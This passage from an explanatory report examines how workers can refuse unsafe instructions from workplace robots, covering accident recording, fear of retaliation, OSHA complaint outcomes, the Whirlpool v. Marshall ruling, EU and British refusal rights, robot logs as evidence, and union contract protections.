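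The Lithuanian factory pays workers bonuses for proposing improvements and for reporting safety or productivity problems, and the Italian warehouse has digital tools for commenting on the safety of its robots. Riso and Adascalitei worry that companies will use what workers report to automate more of the work. Workers who share that worry may not report the robots' mistakes.

Workers can also raise problems when employers consult them. In the 2022 survey, 44% of robot users said their workplace had consulted workers about stressful aspects of the job. The question did not cover unsafe instructions, and the survey did not establish whether the consultation came before or after the workplace began using robots.

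### Accidents caused by an instruction

Robots can make work safer while also giving dangerous instructions. The Lithuanian factory eliminated heavy-lifting injuries after it moved to a more automated site, and workers in the two warehouses no longer walk long distances to fetch items. Improvements like these can lower a company's total injuries even if a robot's false all-clear occasionally causes one.

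Accident records would show that a robot had told a worker to do something unsafe only if somebody asked about it. A report that reads "worker caught her hand in the conveyor while clearing a jam" would be equally accurate whether she acted on her own or a foreman or robot told her to reach in. An investigator who finds no lock on the disconnect switch already has an explanation and may not look for another.

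Standard hazard lists may not prompt the question either. OSHwiki's list for cobots includes collisions, crushing, software errors, unclear signals and too much trust, but has no separate entry for clear but wrong instructions. An investigator could record an accident caused by such an instruction under software errors or too much trust, where it would be hard to find among other kinds of cases.

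The absence of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that such accidents don't happen. To use invented numbers, if wrong instructions from robots caused ten injuries a year in some country, and investigators identified the instruction as a cause in 5% of cases, the chance of a year with no recorded cases would be 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. There would also be few cases to record if, as it seems, hardly any robots give instructions about hazards yet.

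Accidents caused by a robot's unsafe instructions would be easier to identify than those caused by a foreman's spoken order if the robot saved every instruction it gave, not only the ones workers dispute. Investigators would still have to ask the worker whether she obeyed because she believed the robot or because she was afraid to refuse.

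## Fear of discipline and the legal right to refuse

A technician who is sure that the robot is wrong may still reach into the conveyor because she expects to be punished for refusing. In the decision rule from the first section, q is how likely she thinks that punishment is. The evidence on q is indirect. Surveys show what workers fear, official complaints show what some say happened, and rulings show what a few could prove.

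### What workers say keeps them quiet

A survey cited in a Safety+Health article on stop-work authority seems to show widespread fear. The RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers. According to the article, more than 60% said they would not speak up about something unsafe, and workers feared retribution.

The original report supports neither claim. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), written by the firm's staff, reports that employees intervened in 39% of the unsafe actions and conditions they observed. The remaining 61% is a share of events, not of people, and a worker who intervenes two times out of five does sometimes speak up.

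The survey also asked people what usually stopped them when they chose not to intervene in someone's unsafe behavior. The most common answer, from 24.6%, was that the other person would become defensive or angry. Another 19.8% said it wouldn't make a difference. Respondents did not say that supervisors discouraged them from stopping work. But these two answers account for only 44% of respondents, and the report gives no figure for fear of retaliation. Michael Allen, who described that fear to Safety+Health, helped write the original report, so he may have known of answers it left out.

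The survey probably understates the fear of refusing an order, because its question was about a colleague's behavior. In an earlier account of the same survey in *Study*, Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011) report that respondents ranged from oil-rig labourers to chief operating officers, who have little reason to fear discipline. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services.

Fear of an angry reaction, the most common reason for silence, should matter less at the conveyor because a robot doesn't get angry. The second reason, the belief that speaking up won't change anything, could matter more if the robot just repeats its assurance.

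Another survey, by the training company VitalSmarts, covered more than 1,600 frontline workers, managers and safety directors at 30 organisations in 2009. It found that only one in four employees speaks up and tries to correct unsafe conditions, according to ISHN's *Report reveals five threats to workplace safety* (2010). This figure doesn't show whether the others feared punishment. Both firms also sell training, so they have an interest in finding that workers stay silent.

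In the RAD Group's survey, 97% of respondents said their company let them stop unsafe work. According to Mehta (2019), in *Hardwired inhibitions*, Phillip Ragain, one of the firm's researchers, later told a safety conference that such policies address only the fear of formal punishment.

### Reported and proven retaliation

Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to fire or otherwise discriminate against workers for using their rights under the Act. OSHA investigates complaints. The table shows totals from OSHA's published outcomes for cases the agency had formally opened.

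| Outcome | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit in the complaint | 12 (0.4%) | 105 (0.8%) |
| Settled | 412 (15.3%) | 1,865 (14.4%) |
| Settled, other | 263 (9.8%) | 1,578 (12.2%) |
| Dismissed | 1,550 (57.7%) | 6,966 (53.8%) |
| Withdrawn | 451 (16.8%) | 2,443 (18.9%) |
| Total | 2,688 | 12,957 |

OSHA almost never makes a formal finding of retaliation, but that doesn't mean almost all complaints are unfounded, because a strong complaint may well end in a settlement without proving anything. OSHA classes the first three rows as positive outcomes for the worker, and together they make up about 27% of the six-year total.

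A dismissed complaint is also weak evidence that the employer did nothing wrong. The Labor Department's inspector general examined whistleblower investigations from the year to October 2009 and found that about 80% failed at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. That audit is old and covered two other laws, but investigators may be under more pressure now. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the programme's staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, and that it opened 3,352 cases in 2025 under all the laws it enforces. About 70% of the complaints it receives concern workplace safety.

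Many complaints never become formal cases. *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016), written by the head of the whistleblower programme for her staff, reports that OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal 2014 because the law did not protect the worker's refusal. These were 3.9% of the section 11(c) complaints that OSHA closed administratively, which implies about 4,200 such closures in a year. Other workers miss the 30-day deadline or never complain. Nobody counts the workers who refuse a task and suffer no consequences, so we cannot estimate q by dividing complaints by refusals.

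In the technician's example, the prospect of a legal remedy makes her only slightly more willing to refuse. Suppose, generously, that a complaint has a 27% chance of a positive outcome and that a positive outcome repays her whole loss. A reprisal that costs her $20,000 then has an expected cost of $14,600. If the other figures stay as they were in the first section, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, she gives in once the chance of a reprisal reaches about 3.3%, rather than 2.4%. Apart from the 27%, these numbers are invented.

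When a worker says a dismissal was retaliation, the employer often gives a different reason, and outsiders can find it hard to judge who is right, as in a dispute at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a California federal court in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false. Even if he proves his case, it would be weak evidence of how employers treat technicians who refuse a robot's instruction, because he was a senior engineer objecting to a product.

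### Temporary, immigrant and union workers

OSHA's figures don't separate union members, temporary workers or immigrants, so they can't show which groups face the most retaliation. Two cases in Garrahan's memo suggest why temporary workers may be exposed to it. In one, a labourer from a staffing agency complained that both his hands had become infected because of poor protective equipment. After returning to the same site, he complained again and lost his job for alleged insubordination. OSHA wrongly dismissed his case, saying he had done nothing the law protects.

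In the other case, a union hiring hall sent a worker to operate a large machine with many blind spots. He refused to run it without someone to watch for pedestrians, and he says he received no more assignments. The employer said it had paid him for the day and that he had quit. An employer can evidently punish a worker hired this way by not calling him again, which leaves him no dismissal to cite.

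An immigrant whose permission to stay depends on her employer could lose that permission as well as her wages, so she may comply with an unsafe instruction even if she thinks a reprisal is unlikely.

### The American right to refuse

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019), workers have no general right to walk off a job because it may be unsafe, and an employer can ordinarily discipline those who do. The regulation assumes that employers will usually fix a hazard once they know about it, and that workers can otherwise request an inspection. It makes an exception for a worker who must choose between refusing a task and risking death or serious injury. OSHA divides the exception into five conditions:

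1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. She refuses in good faith.
3. She has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
5. Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, without success.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), also involved maintenance on a conveyor. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor of an Ohio appliance factory caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers had to clear it. Several had fallen partly through it before June 1974, when one fell all the way through and died. The company then forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame.

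Twelve days after the death, a foreman walked on part of the frame, then told Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to do their usual work on an old section of the screen. They refused. The company sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

Deemer and Cornwell had already raised the problem with the maintenance superintendent and shown their foreman the dangerous areas. When they asked the plant's safety director for OSHA's contact details, he gave them the details but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer called OSHA the day before they refused the work.

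The trial court found that the men's fear was genuine and that the danger was real. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation but did not review whether the men had met its conditions, because the company hadn't appealed that point.

The ruling left workers with a fairly narrow right. It does not guarantee pay for the time they refuse to work and, unlike many company stop-work policies, does not let them clear other people out of danger. A worker who relies on it risks dismissal if a court later decides that she acted unreasonably, and the technician has to predict that decision while the line is stopped.

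### Applying the conditions to the conveyor

No court appears to have ruled on a worker who refused a robot's instruction, so this is analysis rather than settled law.

The technician has good evidence that the fear is reasonable, because a moving conveyor can take off a hand and a control signal does not count as isolation under the lockout standard. In its guidance to investigators, OSHA says the risk "need not be 'imminent'", although the Supreme Court used that word to describe the kind of situation the regulation covers.

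The technician's employer could argue that a reasonable person would have believed a robot with access to the conveyor's controller. A long record of correct statements by the robot would help this argument, even if nearly all of them were about conveyors that had no power. But the Whirlpool foreman gave a more convincing assurance by walking on the frame himself, and the trial court still found the danger real. Deemer and Cornwell could point to earlier falls and a death, while the technician would have to rely mainly on the missing lock, which would be weaker evidence of danger if OSHA later accepted some electronic forms of isolation.

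Whether the worker refused in good faith depends on her reasons. Her employer might claim that she refused because she dislikes the robot or wanted a break, and could cite earlier jams that she cleared without a lock. She would be more credible if she mentioned the missing lock when she refused.

The third condition could defeat her claim. Investigators must ask whether she could have done a different task, or easily done the same one more safely. If she has a lock and the authority to fit it, flatly refusing to clear the jam may not be reasonable. Saying "I'll clear it once it's locked out" is probably legally safer, because she refuses only the dangerous method. An operator with no lock, no authority to fit one and nobody to call has a stronger case for refusing outright.

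A worker would usually have too little time to get help from OSHA. The agency's budget request says that it met its deadlines for 99% of complaints in fiscal 2025, but those deadlines allow one working day to start an inquiry or five to start an on-site inspection. A jammed conveyor has to be cleared sooner than that. Workers do not have to contact OSHA first if they have no time, and Garrahan criticised investigators who had dismissed cases because the worker hadn't called. If the robot gives a worker the same unsafe instruction every week, though, her employer could argue that she had plenty of time to report it before the latest jam.

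#### Who has to hear the objection

The fifth condition requires her to ask her employer for a correction, and it is unclear whether telling the robot would count. If the company has told staff to report hazards through the robot, she could argue that telling the robot was telling the company. The company could answer that nobody with the power to fix the problem received the message. A call or text to a supervisor would avoid this dispute. The condition applies only "where possible", which should help a technician who can't reach anyone on a night shift.

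An employer might also claim that the robot only gave advice, so nobody ordered the worker to reach in. But if she was free to ignore the robot, the employer has less reason to discipline her for ignoring it.

#### Complaining before refusing

The technician may have some protection even if her refusal fails one of the conditions. Raising a safety concern with an employer is protected separately, and Garrahan told investigators not to close a case just because the refusal was invalid if the worker had also complained. Her example was a maintenance worker at a food factory who objected to opening a silo hatch while sugar was passing through it, later refused the job, and then reported an illness caused by dust. Investigators needed to consider the complaint, the refusal and the report of illness separately.

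Asking a supervisor "Where is the lock?" is therefore legally safer than refusing without explanation. The law is difficult even for the people who enforce it, and technicians can hardly be expected to know it better. About 22% of the cases that OSHA's review committees discussed in fiscal 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule.

Workers who refuse together may have further protection. The Supreme Court noted in Whirlpool that federal labour law protects employees' right to strike over safety. A technician working alone at one of the isolated workstations described in the previous section would find that right harder to use.

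### The rules in the EU and Britain

Under Article 8 of the EU's framework directive on workplace safety, 89/391/EEC, workers who leave their workstation or a dangerous area because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" must not suffer any disadvantage for doing so. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so the details vary.

Another part of Article 8 fits the conveyor case better. It applies when there is serious and imminent danger and a worker can't contact the superior responsible. The employer must ensure she can take appropriate steps to avoid the danger, given her knowledge and the equipment she has. She must not be worse off for doing so unless she acted carelessly or negligently. If a robot has taken over a supervisor's work on the night shift, she could argue that no responsible superior was available, though this reading is also untested.

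In Britain, section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who leave, or refuse to return to, a dangerous place of work. They must reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent, and it must be a danger they could not reasonably be expected to avert.

| | United States | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of danger | Death or serious injury | Serious, imminent and unavoidable | Serious and imminent |
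| Effect of a safer option | May defeat the claim | Danger may not be "unavoidable" | May defeat the claim |
| Time to contact the regulator | Part of the test | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |

Under the European rules as written, a worker has to prove less in an emergency, because she doesn't have to show that an inspector would have come too late. But in all three systems, having a lock within reach that would keep the machine off could weaken her case for abandoning the job. All three are better suited to a worker escaping danger than to one who wants five minutes to make a machine safe.

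### The robot's log as evidence

A robot that records its conversations could give the technician evidence that workers rarely have when a foreman gives an order aloud. The log might show that the robot told her to reach in, that she said there was no lock, and that a manager received her objection ten minutes before disciplining her. It could also show whether any sensor reading supported the robot's claim. These records would help her prove that the danger was real and that her employer knew about it.

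The same log could hurt her. It might record the refusal and the delay but not the missing lock, and it would show every earlier jam she cleared without objecting. Her employer keeps the log and can choose which parts to submit. In the OSHA complaint process, the employer learns the worker's identity and sends a written response, which she can then rebut. Her rebuttal can be much more effective if she has her own copy of the record, or at least a photograph of the switch.

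### Discipline by software

Employers can already use safety monitoring to discipline workers. The British magazine Hazards reports that Amazon combined cameras in delivery vans with an app that it presented as a safety measure. The system reported driving behavior to managers, and drivers could lose bonuses or face disciplinary action as a result. The magazine also cites an International Labour Organization warning that monitoring can lead to automated reprimands or penalties for workers who miss performance targets.

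A worker who is penalised automatically for working safely could struggle to prove retaliation. Suppose software cuts the bonus of everyone who delays the line for more than ten minutes. A technician who waits for a lock loses money, but her employer can say it treated her like any other slow worker. In Whirlpool, the Supreme Court defined discrimination as treating an employee less favourably than others in a similar situation. It said the reprimands clearly met this definition but left open whether the six hours of lost pay did. An automatic deduction resembles the lost pay more closely than the reprimands.

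Some new laws limit what software may decide. A California law of September 2026 concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a restriction would do little for a technician whose manager reads the robot's report and then dismisses her. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats certain systems as high-risk, including those used to make decisions about promotion and dismissal, allocate tasks or monitor performance. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules could cover a robot that assigns work and reports refusals, but they don't give workers a specific right to refuse its instructions.

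### Union agreements

Unions have negotiated some protections that laws don't provide. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) describes a contract between the Transport Workers Union and the Central Ohio Transit Authority that requires the union's consent before the authority introduces autonomous vehicles. In 2023 negotiations, the Teamsters won limits on cameras in UPS trucks and a promise that their members would do any new jobs created by technology. Other contracts bar software from fully replacing human decision-making, or let workers contest algorithmic decisions.

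These clauses mostly concern jobs, surveillance and management decisions. None of them covers dangerous instructions from a robot, but a union could adapt them fairly easily. A contract could require that a trained person settle any dispute about isolation, that the machine stay stopped until then, and that the worker receive a copy of the robot's log. It could also exclude time spent waiting for a lock from performance scores, which would help protect workers from the automatic penalties that retaliation law may not cover.

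Most American workers don't belong to a union, so they would depend on their employer to adopt such rules voluntarily. In the EU, the framework directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about planning and introducing new technology. Workers could use that consultation to ask who will respond when they dispute the robot's instruction, and whether the company will discipline them for waiting for a response.
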